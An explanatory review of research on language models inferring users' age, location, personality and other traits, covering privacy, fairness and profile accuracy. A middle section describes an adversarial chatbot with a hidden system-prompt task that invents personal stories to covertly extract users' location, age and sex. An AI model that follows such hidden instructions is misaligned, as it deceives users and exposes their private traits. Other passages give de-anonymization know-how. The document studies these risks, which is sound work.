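# Language models that infer who their users are: trust, fraud, misinformation, privacy and fairness

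## How language models form a picture of their users

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. People write to these services about their jobs, illnesses and plans, and their messages contain clues about who they are. User modelling is the practice of inferring a person's traits, preferences or behaviour from data about them. The conclusions a system holds about one person form a user profile, which may be a description in plain English ("retired, lives near the coast, keeps bees") or a row of numbers that a human reader can't interpret.

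In *User Modeling in the Era of Large Language Models*, Tan and Jiang (2023) surveyed the field just as researchers were starting to use language models in it. They divide user data into what people write, such as posts and reviews, and what they do, such as following, buying and rating.

### Before language models

Early methods for text counted how often each word occurred in a person's posts, ignoring grammar and word order, and a classifier learned which counts went with which trait. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a survey, describes a study of 71,000 blogs that used similarly simple features (parts of speech, function words, links and vocabulary) to infer the bloggers' age and gender. Topic models later grouped words that tend to occur together, so a program could describe someone's writing as mostly about gardening, with a little about football. Graph methods used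 records of who follows whom and who bought what. One of them, matrix factorization, gives every user and every film a short list of numbers and recommends the films whose numbers best match the user's.

Facebook likes can reveal a lot about a person. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) predicted personal traits from the likes of 58,466 American volunteers. It reduced a table of nearly 56,000 different likes to at most 100 numbers per person, then fitted ordinary regressions to traits known from profiles, questionnaires and photographs. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time, and given one gay and one straight man, 88% of the time. The predictions relied very little on open declarations. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly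 gay page, and a like for "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

These methods needed labelled examples and usually a separate model for each question, whereas a language model needs only a request in ordinary words. Tan and Jiang give the example of asking whether someone who bought an Apple Watch yesterday would consider running shoes. However, one study in their survey found that language models without special training predicted ratings less well than conventional recommenders, which had data on the behaviour of thousands of other customers.

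### Stated, inferred, memorized, stored

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is a nurse, which is a stated fact. She then complains that her ward was short-staffed again and that the buses had stopped by the time she got out. If the model concludes that she works late shifts and doesn't drive, it has made an attribute inference, meaning it has deduced unstated traits from what she wrote. If the model can reproduce her phone number because its training text included a web page with the number, that is memorization. If the chatbot saves a note ("nurse, late shifts") and uses it next week, the note is part of chatbot memory.

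These are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Deleting the note doesn't stop the model from drawing the same inference from the next complaint about the buses, and neither does removing the phone number from the training text. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, objected that privacy research was concentrating on memorized training data while models were becoming much better at deducing personal facts from new text. The imbalance lasted. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sorted 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorization or with cryptographic protection for chats.

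Mireshghallah and Li also describe a case that fits none of the four headings. ChatGPT's research mode, which searches the web, found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a page's code. The model had looked the name up rather than memorized or deduced it. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

A model's guess about a user can affect them even if nobody reads it, because it can change the answer they get. Implicit personalization means changing an answer according to a guess about the user that the user neither supplied nor requested. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests that the user is American, so the model answers "brown". If the user had written "colour", the answer would be "black and white".

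Jin and colleagues give this a causal definition. Write B for the user's background and Y for the model's answer. Implicit personalization occurs if there are two backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)),

where "do" means setting the background while leaving the meaning of the question alone. They saw no way to set B directly inside a model, so they rewrite each question in the style of the other group, keep its meaning, and compare the answers. The definition is neutral about whether the behaviour is good. The football answer helps the user. Giving poorer students a worse education plainly harms them. Agreeing with someone who believes misinformation may please that person and hurt everyone else.

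Much research on personalization avoids having models guess about users at all. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized chatbots affect people over time, gave the model users' questionnaire answers and summaries of earlier conversations and told it not to speculate further. Its results therefore cover personalization based on information users supplied, not on a model's own inferences.

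### Three places where a profile can exist

The most visible kind of profile is text that a model writes when given a person's history. Tan and Jiang show a model three news headlines from one reader's history: an outcry over deaths in Amazon's warehouses, the arrest of four flight attendants at Miami's airport, and a list of America's cheapest cities. The model describes the reader as a consumer, a frequent traveller and a budget-conscious person looking to move. When asked for topics and regions based on much the same headlines, it lists travel, business, economy and labour rights, plus Florida. This second profile stays fairly close to what the person read, while the first treats reading about an airport as evidence of flying often.

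Such histories also go directly into prompts, the text that a model receives with a request. Tan and Jiang distinguish three ways of doing this and illustrate them with product ratings. In one example, a customer has given five stars to four nail-art products, and the model must predict the customer's rating for a set of nail polish. The same customer might also have rated 300 unrelated things.

| Prompt | What the model receives before it predicts the rating |
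|---|---|
| Full history | All 304 ratings, kettles and phone cases included |
| Retrieved history | The few past ratings most relevant to nail polish |
| History plus written profile | A summary ("buys nail-art supplies, rarely gives fewer than four stars"), then the same few ratings |

Giving the model a user's full history is the simplest option, and in studies that Tan and Jiang cite, longer histories gave better results. But the history soon exceeds the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, which was tight in 2023. Retrieval gets around the limit, but its search step may miss an important purchase. A written profile condenses the whole history, and its contents depend on the task. One system summarized a customer's most common high and low scores when predicting ratings, and a researcher's interests when choosing citations. A profile also adds earlier conclusions to the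 evidence the model receives, so a wrong guess in it can skew every later prediction.

Saved chatbot memory is the second place. A chatbot writes notes in one conversation and uses them in later ones, so its profile of the user persists without the original text. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes designs that revise this profile over repeated interactions. The system in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) stores concrete content separately from its estimate of the user's current condition, which it updates during the conversation. That separation seems sensible because "has two children" usually stays true much longer than "seems discouraged".

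A model may also hold an unwritten profile of its user in its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a trait from these numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this with the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social class, and trained probes on the resulting conversations. The best probes identified the right group in 94 to 98% of conversations not used in training.

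*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that a classifier using only words and fragments of words, without a language model, scored 92 to 98% on the same conversations. The role-played users had written their traits into the text, so the probes' scores don't show whether the model contains a profile of the user.

Chen and colleagues also have evidence that Garg's comparison does not address. When they shifted the model's activations towards one group or another, its answers changed. With the user set to low socioeconomic status, a chatbot that had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii claimed that there were no direct ones. Across 30 questions for each trait, GPT-4 matched the altered answers to the intended groups at least 93% of the time. These directions can therefore steer answers, but it is harder to say whether the model relies on them in ordinary use.

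Probes can detect a trait inside a model even when the trait doesn't affect the model's answers. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes recovered the gender of the name at the end of a message with 72% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, yet the name did not change the answers. Writing style was much easier to detect and did change them. A model's internal profile of a user may also shift during a conversation. According to *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a few turns can flip a model's internal representation of a statement from false to true. That finding is about facts, but it is a reason not to assume that a model represents a user's trait the same way at the end of a chat as at the start.

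### What profiles are for

Tan and Jiang divide the uses into personalization and the detection of suspicious users. Personalization fits recommendations, assistants, tutoring and health advice to the individual. Detection looks for fraudsters, spammers and people who post hate speech or spread false news, often by learning what normal behaviour looks like and flagging departures from it. The same history can serve both purposes. For example, someone with a record of hateful posts might get different recommendations and also closer monitoring. A false flag can do much more harm than a bad film suggestion, because the person may lose their account.

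Their list of open problems from 2023 starts with hallucination, in which a model produces fluent statements that its input does not support. A claim in a user's profile should be grounded, meaning that something the user said or did supports it. "Frequent traveller" looks doubtful by that standard. They also list privacy and security, because personalization relies on sensitive data and attackers had already extracted names, email addresses and phone numbers from models' training data. They want systems to earn trust by explaining their conclusions, giving the same result when a request is reworded, and letting users correct them. On fairness, they warn that models pick up stereotypes from their training text, and that data from an unequal society make it hard to personalize without repeating the inequality.

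Tan and Jiang's most important criticism is probably that researchers tended to evaluate the final prediction but not the steps before it, including the profile. A recommender can sell more shoes even if its customer profiles are wrong, and nobody would notice. Their survey has the same weakness. It presents the profile from three headlines as confirmation that models summarize users well, although there was no actual reader to check it against.

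### Measuring a guess

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the system flags. Both depend on the threshold the operator sets, and precision also depends heavily on the base rate, or how common the trait is among everyone examined.

The 88% figure for gay and straight men measures how often the model can tell which is which when given one man from each group, but only 4.3% of the men in the study were labelled gay. In a group of 10,000 such men, 430 would be gay. As a rough illustration, a model with that score could identify 80% of the gay men (its recall) while wrongly flagging 20% of the others. It would flag 344 men correctly and 1,914 wrongly, so only about 15% of the men it flagged would be gay (its precision). A program that labelled every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time but would identify none of the gay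 men.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed users the chatbot's guesses about them, each with a percentage. If the percentages are well calibrated, about 80% of the guesses marked 80% are correct. When 19 people tried the dashboard, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns, but this overall accuracy doesn't show whether guesses marked 95% were right more often than those marked 60%. Sometimes a model gives no percentage to check, as in Tan and Jiang's nail-polish example, where the prompt asked for a star rating and a percentage but the model returned only the stars.

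### Who holds the profile

The chatbot's provider has the most information about users because it can access their conversations, the saved memory and the model's activations. How long it keeps the conversations depends on its policy, which can change. Mireshghallah and Li report that in September 2025 Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years for consumers who did not opt out of having their chats used for training.

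A business that uses someone else's model, by contrast, already has its customers' purchase or reading histories. It sends these to the model and gets profiles back. One news recommender in Tan and Jiang's survey profiles readers this way, including any who have never used a chatbot, and uses the inferred topics and regions to predict which articles they will click.

Anyone can collect a stranger's public posts, paste them into a chatbot and ask where the writer lives. Kosinski and colleagues anticipated this in 2013, when they listed Facebook friends alongside companies and governments as people who might run such predictions. Someone who objects to a provider's profile of them knows whom to ask about it, but they may never learn that a stranger has made one, and there is no settings page for controlling it.

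## What can be inferred from a person's text and logs

Suppose someone complains on Reddit that they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn at a nasty intersection on their way to work. When Staab and colleagues gave this comment to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, it inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne.

Millions of people have a commute and a junction they hate, so the main cue to the writer's location is the unusual term "hook turn". The model then needs to know that Melbourne is famous for hook turns, in which a driver who wants to go right waits on the left side of the road until the lights change. The prompt presents the task as a guessing game and tells the model to reason step by step and give its three best guesses in order. Melbourne would come first here, perhaps followed by other Australian cities.

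Other cues take more reasoning. Someone who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade was about six then, so a model can work out their current age. A Swiss student who mentions "obligatory RS" before university is probably a man, because RS is basic military training, which is compulsory only for men.

Some guesses rely only on statistics. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts from census records of foreign-born New Yorkers, such as their area, job and citizenship, and had it guess another. For birthplace, income and gender, it performed nearly as well as conventional classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. Such guesses can be good on average and still be quite wrong about a particular person.

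### Reading posts and steering conversations

Staab and colleagues define two adversaries, meaning parties who want someone's personal facts. One of them only reads. It has a dataset of pairs (u, t), where t is text that user u wrote. A fixed template turns the text into a prompt P(t), and the model M returns a list of attributes and values:

M(P(t)) = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₖ, vₖ)}.

A guess (a, v) is correct if v equals uᵃ, the user's true value for attribute a. For the Melbourne commuter, a is location and v is Melbourne. The template is the same for every user, so the adversary can't use it to add outside information about a particular user.

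The other adversary runs a chatbot. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see, is S = (Tₚ, Tₕ), where Tₚ is a public task, such as helping with travel plans, and Tₕ is the hidden task of extracting personal facts. In round i the user sends a message mᵢ and the model writes two responses. The user sees only the public one, rᵢᵖ. The operator receives the hidden one, rᵢʰ, which records what the model has inferred so far. This adversary can ask for any missing clue, as long as the user doesn't notice.

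### Facts in public posts

To test what models can infer from text people have already written, Staab and colleagues sampled 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They labelled eight attributes by hand and rated each label for certainty and difficulty. They could search the web for the hardest cases and see which forum a comment came from (r/Houston, for example), which the models could not. Nine models then guessed the 1,066 labels of which the labellers were at least quite certain. GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and a correct answer among its three guesses for 95.2%.

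| Attribute | Form of the answer | Labels | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Two options | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | Free text | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | Four options | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | Free text | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | Within five years, if exact | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | Free text | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | Six options | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | Five brackets | 40 | 62.5% |

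Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true, so the scores measure how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. They cover only facts that those readers could find, in forums chosen because people reveal such facts there. The 62.5% score for income, for example, applies only to users whose income the readers had labelled, not to Reddit users in general. The labels seem fairly sound. When a second person relabelled about a quarter of the data, the two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4 matched 92.7% of those 222.

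In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly inferred the gender of 90.2% of 1,900 writers from their tweets. The best entry in a 2018 competition, trained specifically for this task, had reached 82.2% on a similar set.

Staab and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the Reddit comments. They gave models the opening words of 720 of the longer comments and asked them to continue. The models reproduced a few widely copied items, such as jokes and web addresses, but not the users' own writing.

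The low cost may matter more than the accuracy, since a patient person could always have made these inferences by hand. Two people spent 112 hours labelling the profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4, running eight requests at a time, took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. Accuracy also rose with model size. In Meta's Llama 2 family, the smallest version scored 51% and the largest 66%. All nine models tested date from 2023, and today's are much more capable.

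### After anonymization

An obvious defence is to delete the revealing words. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that detects places, organizations, people, dates, ages and numbers, and replaced everything it found with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, a much smaller drop than one would expect with every detected place name removed. The tool leaves in clues such as "hook turn" and Singaporean slang because they don't fall into any of the categories it detects.

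The protection worked best where people had stated facts openly. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest. The percentages for the hardest group are consistent with only 13 labels, so the drop there would amount to one fewer correct guess.

Chat histories present the same problem on a larger scale, because companies and researchers share them after removing identifying details. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers could check guesses against what the volunteers reported about themselves, which was not possible in the Reddit study.

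The unfiltered histories contained 1.24 million messages, and 34.5% of them revealed something personal. That figure is probably too high, because the model that sorted the messages was instructed to treat questions as being about the person asking them. Work, education and daily habits came up most often. Only 1.5% of the revealing messages were mainly about the user's age, and 0.3% about gender.

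Zaman and Garimella then used Llama-3.3-70B, a model that anyone can download, to remove messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model guessed each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. They report F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the groups and weighted by group size. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

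The age result is weaker than it looks because a conventional classifier trained on vocabulary, style and topics reached 0.48. The language model clearly outperformed that classifier on country, where the classifier scored 0.52, and on gender, where it scored 0.64. But place names may explain part of the country result. The paper's introduction describes software that removed names of people and places, but its methods section describes using that software only to count disclosures, and only in English messages. Brazilians' use of Portuguese also revealed their country.

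The model guessed gender almost as accurately from the first 5% of each user's history (73%) as from the full history (76%). Guessing that every user was a man would have been right 66% of the time. Accuracy for country improved more with the full history, from 59% to 81%.

The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It got about 200 users' countries wrong, naming the United States or Britain for 113 of them. Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of the explanations the model gave for its guesses. These explanations treated questions about programming or finance as signs of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and modern software as a sign of youth. A model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer, but here the errors match the explanations. After users' statements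 about themselves were deleted, the model still had its stereotypes, so it exposed the traits of users who fitted them and misdescribed the others.

### Chats compared with searches and videos

Search engines and video sites have collected personal data for much longer than chatbots have. For 212 of the Indian volunteers, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories, and they ran the same model on each source. The scores are again weighted F1.

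| Attribute | YouTube viewing | YouTube searches | Google Search | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | **0.54** |
| Education | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.73 | **0.78** |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.46 | **0.52** |
| Religion | 0.72 | **0.83** | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Income | 0.51 | 0.55 | **0.62** | 0.56 |
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.89 | **0.90** | 0.88 |

ChatGPT conversations gave the best results for age, education and voting, which people tend to reveal while explaining a situation. Searches did better on religion and income. For example, a YouTube search for "namaz ka tarika" (how to perform the Muslim prayer) is a very strong clue to someone's religion. Viewing histories were usually worst, partly because people watch things passively and household members share accounts.

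Some of the high scores should be compared with the score from giving the same answer for everyone. The group had 174 men and 38 women, so calling everyone a man would score about 0.74 for gender. For religion, the comparison depends on how many of the volunteers were Hindu. If four in five were, as in India as a whole, answering "Hindu" every time would score about 0.71, the same as the model achieved with ChatGPT histories. Its score with YouTube searches would still be well above that. The differences in gender scores between ChatGPT histories and the two kinds of search come from only a few people.

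Zaman and Garimella also asked the volunteers about their caste, but chose not to test whether it could be inferred, because a demonstration might make automated caste profiling seem respectable.

### What a conversation draws out

Besides reading old messages, a chatbot can ask questions designed to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues tested a chatbot that had the hidden task of working out users' location, age and sex. They used simulated users because testing it on real people would have raised serious ethical problems. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot invented stories about its own life and followed them with casual questions about topics such as local beer, traffic or childhood memories. Each simulated user had a made-up profile and instructions not to reveal their location, age or sex in any obvious way. Over 224 conversations with 20 profiles,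 the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time (60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex). The location result is the most impressive, because random guesses about sex would be right about half the time.

A chatbot with no hidden task can also learn a lot about a user if the subject is personal enough. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used 240 profiles from a US national health survey, each with 21 attributes. Anthropic's Claude played the person in each profile, with instructions to chat casually, treat personal information as private and deflect questions that felt too sensitive. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played an ordinary supportive chatbot without access to the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript separately and offered up to three guesses for every attribute it found evidence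 of.

The model found evidence of about nine of the 21 attributes per conversation. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of these, or about seven, and one of its first three guesses was right for 94.3%, or between eight and nine.

In the worst case, the model correctly inferred 11 attributes on its first guess and 15 within three guesses. The resulting profile described a married 43-year-old mother with a master's degree who diagnosed and treated patients in a hospital. She had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year but was no longer getting it. Her colleagues could probably recognize her from this profile, which came from a single informal chat about feeling low.

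How often GPT-5.4 guessed, and how often it was right, varied widely by attribute. It guessed at mental health conditions in 234 of the 240 conversations, and its first guess was right in 95% of those. It guessed at sex in only 61 conversations but was right every time. It guessed at occupation in 108, with 65% of first guesses correct, and at how often the person received emotional support in 164, with only 40% correct. Allowing three guesses can also overstate the model's accuracy, because distress has just three levels on the survey's scale and naming all of them is bound to include the right one.

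Longer conversations revealed only slightly more, and severely distressed people were no more exposed than others. These people were simulated, however. Wang and colleagues compared their transcripts with real counselling sessions, in which the model found evidence of almost the same number of attributes (9.11 against 9.03) but a quite different mix. Signs of mental health conditions appeared in 98% of the simulated conversations and 58% of the real ones, while signs of the person's sex appeared in 25% and 86%. The study therefore probably overstates how much real users would reveal about their diagnoses and understates how much they would reveal about characteristics such as sex. The method is also somewhat circular, because one model wrote the clues and another interpreted them, and real people may hint at their lives in less predictable ways.

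### Personality

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A questionnaire gives each person a score on every trait. Researchers compare a model's scores with the questionnaire scores using the correlation, r, which is 0 if the two have no linear relationship and 1 if they have a perfect positive one.

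Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer the personality traits of 1,000 adults from each person's latest 200 Facebook status updates, without training for the task. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the adults' scores on a 100-question personality test. This was similar to the accuracy of earlier systems built for the purpose, and the first 20 updates provided much of it. As a rough guide, a model with a correlation of 0.3 would place about 60 people in 100 on the correct side of the average for a trait, compared with 50 by guessing.

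People who know the user may not do much better. Facebook friends of 68 of the users filled in a short questionnaire about them, and the friends' ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.30. The group was small and the questionnaire crude, but the result suggests that the models' scores are modest partly because the task is hard.

Chatbots can infer personality more accurately when they ask relevant questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to draw out information relevant to personality reached an average correlation of 0.44, with correlations for individual traits ranging from 0.25 to 0.64.

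Ordinary chats are a harder test, because people use chatbots to get things done. *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 668 users in the United States and Britain, more than 62,000 chats in all. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that the study's trained model predicted traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability with up to 60% accuracy. That figure can't be compared directly with a correlation, and how good it is depends on how many levels of each trait the model had to choose between.

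Recorded interviews have given the most contradictory results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) found that three models had limited ability to infer personality from 555 interviews about recent experiences. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used 518 of these interviews to test whether training a model on them would help. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini for scores directly. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini twice on 80% of the participants' interviews and questionnaire scores, then tested it on the rest. The table compares their correlations with those for GPT-4 on Facebook posts.

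| Trait | Facebook posts, untrained GPT-4 | Interviews, untrained GPT-5 mini | Interviews, trained GPT-4.1 mini (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.09, −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Extraversion | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0.39, 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.42, 0.40 |

The untrained GPT-5 mini was close to useless on these interviews, although they averaged almost 3,000 words each. With training, the correlation for conscientiousness reached about 0.7, which is unusually high for this field. But the participants came from five separate studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured or traumatized adults, students and local residents, and each study asked different questions. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could do fairly well by recognizing which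 group a person belonged to, which may explain part of the correlation.

Training also helped in job-related assessments. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that scores matched self-ratings better the more closely researchers adapted the model to the task, and that untrained models did worst. However, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026) found that untrained models agreed moderately well with self-ratings. Its participants spoke or wrote freely, in streams of thought and daily video diaries, which may reveal more about a person than an interviewer's questions about a stressful event.

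People may believe a model's profile of them even if it is wrong. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), participants who had talked to a chatbot rated its profile of them as accurate as their questionnaire results. These ratings measure how convincing the profile is, not how accurate it is.

### Why some things are harder to infer

Facts such as a person's home town or age can be revealed by a single sentence. Once the Melbourne commuter had mentioned a "hook turn", a thousand other comments might have added little evidence of where they lived. The difficulty of inferring such facts therefore depends mostly on whether people mention something that specific. They often do for location but rarely for income, which is also a definite fact but had the lowest accuracy in the Reddit study and one of the lowest scores in the Indian study.

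Tastes leave more traces, but each trace is ambiguous. Someone who looks up motorcycles may want one or may be helping a nephew with his homework, so a model needs repeated evidence over time. Inferring other traits from a taste is even riskier. Zaman and Garimella describe women whom the model classified as men because they had searched for motorcycles, whisky or technical certificates. It also classified poorer users as rich because they looked up expensive products, and rich users as middle-class because they made the same ordinary searches as everyone else.

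Personality is harder still to infer because a trait score compares a person with others across many situations. Filing a tax return early is slight evidence of conscientiousness, and a model must weigh many such details without knowing how most people would behave. It also has to guess how people rate themselves. Peters and Matz found that GPT-4 scored users too low on conscientiousness and agreeableness and too high on neuroticism. A model trained on real questionnaire scores can learn to correct these errors, though it may also learn patterns specific to the group it was trained on.

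The questionnaires are imperfect as well. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues used one with only two questions per trait, and the two openness questions agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.43 (1 is perfect). Even a perfect judge of openness could therefore expect a correlation of only about 0.65 with the questionnaire's scores. Results also depend on the setting. Openness was the one trait that the trained model of Zhu and colleagues could not predict at all, but *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* describes a system that learned from over three million job interviews and reached 0.45 on openness, well above its average of 0.37.

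## Whether an inferred profile can be trusted

The results so far suggest that language models infer personal traits accurately, but that is not enough for a service to rely on the profiles they write. Accuracy in a test does not always carry over to everyone the service profiles, accurate guesses about single traits do not always add up to an accurate profile, and an accurate profile does not always lead to better answers.

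### Facts that people could check

In the Reddit study by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, or about 911 of 1,066. The study covered eight attributes for each of 520 profiles, which makes 4,160 possible facts, and the labellers were confident about only the 1,066, roughly a quarter. GPT-4's accuracy on all 4,160 could be anywhere from 22%, if it got all the other facts wrong, to 96%, if it got them all right. It is probably well below 85.5%, because when a careful reader can find no clue to a fact in what someone wrote, there is usually little for a model to use either.

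The 85.5% figure is a fairer guide if a service leaves a field blank when it has little evidence. If the service fills in every field for every user, most of its guesses are of a kind the study didn't test.

Users can check inferences about themselves that outsiders could not verify. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their exported chats. Almost all of them rated twelve inferences, two from each of six categories such as goals and relationships. In each category, the user picked one inference and the software added the most sensitive of the rest. The users rated 166 of the 215 inferences accurate (77%) and 34 inaccurate, and were neutral about the other 15. These were not a random sample of what the model had inferred, and people may accept a plausible description of their personality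 even if it is wrong.

### Several guesses at once

Most profiles combine several traits. If GPT-4's errors on sex, location, age and occupation are independent, its chance of getting all four right for one person is the product of its accuracies on the labelled users:

0.978 × 0.862 × 0.783 × 0.716 ≈ 0.47.

More than half of such profiles would therefore contain at least one mistake. With all eight attributes, only about 17% would be entirely correct.

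The errors may well not be independent, since every trait is hard to infer for someone who reveals little about themselves. If the errors are concentrated in the same profiles, the share with all four traits right could reach 71.6%, the accuracy for occupation alone. If they are spread across as many profiles as possible, the share drops to about 34%.

How much a mistake in a profile matters depends on how the profile is used. An advertiser can tolerate a wrong occupation, but a wrong age is more serious if a service uses it to decide what someone is allowed to do.

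### Five requirements

A trustworthy profile needs guesses that are accurate, well calibrated, and grounded in something the user said or did. The guesses should also be stable, meaning that the model reaches the same conclusions when someone rewords the request. The user should be able to see the guesses and correct them.

A guess can be accurate but badly grounded. In Tan and Jiang's example, the model called a reader a frequent traveller, apparently because of a headline about Miami's airport. If this reader happens to fly every week, the guess is right, but the same reasoning will probably fail on the next person who reads about an airport.

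### Grounding, and predicting what someone does next

Researchers can ground a profile by making the model list its evidence. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) does this with records of searches and clicks. One model condenses each day's activity into short notes about what the user was trying to do. Another groups the notes and writes a persona for each group, with a label, a few descriptions and a list of the supporting notes. On a large Korean online service, users averaged 291 actions over two weeks, which became 84 notes and then about five personas.

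A separate model judges whether the notes support the wording. For a persona with supporting notes E and K descriptions, the truthfulness score is

T = ½ [J(label, E) + (1/K) Σ J(descriptionₖ, E)],

where J is the judge's score from 0 to 1. On the Korean data, Claude 4.5 scored 0.77 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.73. Nearly all the notes that Claude listed did fit its personas, so its main problem was wording that went further than the notes.

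To improve on this, Choi and colleagues had a smaller model, Gemma3-27B, write several sets of personas for each of 500 users and trained it to prefer the sets with better scores. Its truthfulness on the Korean data rose to 0.89. For one user, the description changed from "practical homemaker and household manager" before training to "household shopper with frequent Costco use" afterwards, which is plainer and much easier to defend.

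They also tested whether the personas could predict behaviour. For each of 300 people in an old set of AOL search records, software used the person's persona to rank all the searches the group made in the following week. A ranking counted as a hit if its top ten included at least one of that person's own searches. A random ranking would be a hit about 3% of the time.

| Model writing the personas | Truthfulness | Hit in the top ten |
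|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.65 | 27% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.64 | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.61 | 29% |
| Qwen3-80b | 0.55 | 31% |
| Gemma3-27B, trained | 0.79 | 40% |

The trained model did best on both measures, and Choi and colleagues conclude that better personas predict better. But among the four untrained models, the two with the most truthful personas made the worst predictions. A business that judges profiles only by how well they predict clicks could easily choose less truthful ones.

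Some of the scores also make the predictions look better than they are. On the Korean service, 74% of the 100-item lists included something the user went on to open. But users opened roughly 150 items in the week, so about 28% of random 100-item lists would have done the same. The personas seem to capture recurring interests. Someone who often looks up tennis players will probably do so again next week, but that reveals little about how they would vote or whether they would repay a loan.

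A high truthfulness score doesn't guarantee that a persona is true either. The judge reads the notes rather than the original clicks, so if a note misinterprets a search, the persona can repeat the error and still score well. A model can also draw false inferences from real messages. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, one ChatGPT user had pasted in a job advertisement, and the model took a detail in it as a fact about the user. The model also inferred a habit from another user's single request. The software linked each inference to the messages behind it, so the users could at least see where it had gone wrong.

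### Confidence and consistency

To check calibration, researchers sort guesses into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the N guesses. Suppose a model makes 100 guesses at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. Its error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. The overall accuracy of 65% would not reveal that the overconfidence is all in the guesses people are most likely to believe.

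A model can also be well calibrated for one group but not another. Across all conversation turns in Chen and colleagues' dashboard study, the guesses were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. If the dashboard's confidence percentages were about the same for both groups, they can't have been well calibrated for both. The gap in accuracy is uncertain, however, because the study included only eight men and eleven women.

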